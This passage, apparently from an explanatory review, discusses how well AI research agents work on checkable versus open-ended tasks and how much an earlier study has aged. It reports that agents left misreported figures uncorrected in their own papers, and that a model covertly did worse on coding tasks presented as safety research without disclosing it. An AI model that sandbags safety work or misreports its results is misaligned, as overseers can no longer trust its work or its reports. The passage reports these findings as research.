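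OpenAI's account of its own progress fits this division of labour. In a September report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), it said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. In ResearchArena, the agents made these decisions. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

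### Where the distinction breaks down

Agents can fail even when their answers can be checked. In InnovationEval, agents had a fixed metric to improve but still fell far short of a human technique. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). Programmers can usually test such code, so the agents probably failed because the work was hard.

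The distinction also can't explain the mismatched numbers in the 117 papers, since those were easy to check. The agents reviewed their own work, and nothing forced them to correct the errors that a careful check would have found. A check helps an agent when the agent can't skip or alter it. Lean rejects a faulty proof whatever its author believes, and Amazon's agents could not edit the program that scored them.

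The distinction also breaks down because agents are improving at work that is hard to score. METR had models design new evaluations of AI systems, which is close to designing an experiment because the designer must decide what would count as evidence. METR's researchers then judged the results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

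These findings suggest that the gap between checkable and open-ended work may be temporary. It is hard to say how long it will last, because progress on open-ended tasks is difficult to measure. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers, expects trends on these tasks to remain hard to establish.

Amazon's project is another counterexample. During an experiment on something else, the agent noticed that the purchase data covered only about 17% of the catalogue, so the system could never recommend the remaining books. It designed a way to include those books using their text descriptions, which expanded coverage 5.8-fold. The agent found this worthwhile problem without being asked, because its instructions happened to include statistics about the data and success was easy to confirm by counting the books. An agent looking for a gap in a research literature has neither advantage.

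An AI can also do poor or unreliable work when it has the skill to do better. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks presented as safety research, and 16% when the same kind of work was presented as capabilities research. The model did not disclose that it was doing worse.

### How far has the study aged?

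The models in the study are now several generations old. By December 2026, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra had followed GPT-5.4, and Opus 4.8, 5 and 5.5 had followed Claude Opus 4.6. At METR's doubling rate, the time horizon of the best models would have roughly tripled in the six months after the study appeared in May. The October revision covers only the original three models. Zhang and colleagues say they tested so few agents because of their budget, and they have released the scaffold so that others can run newer ones.

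The misreporting rates are probably the most outdated result, since most of GPT-6 Astra's papers passed the integrity checks in *Into the Unknown*. The finding that agents design weak experiments is less outdated, since Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol still relied on thin evidence in the shadow evaluation. But those two models also have successors, and GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in ResearchFlow-Eval.

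The models' age alone doesn't explain the study's result, because Opus 4.6 was already good enough for the work at Anthropic and Amazon. It's less clear whether newer models are better at choosing a research question, since most of the later tests gave them one. Rerunning the 13 seeds with current models would test this directly.
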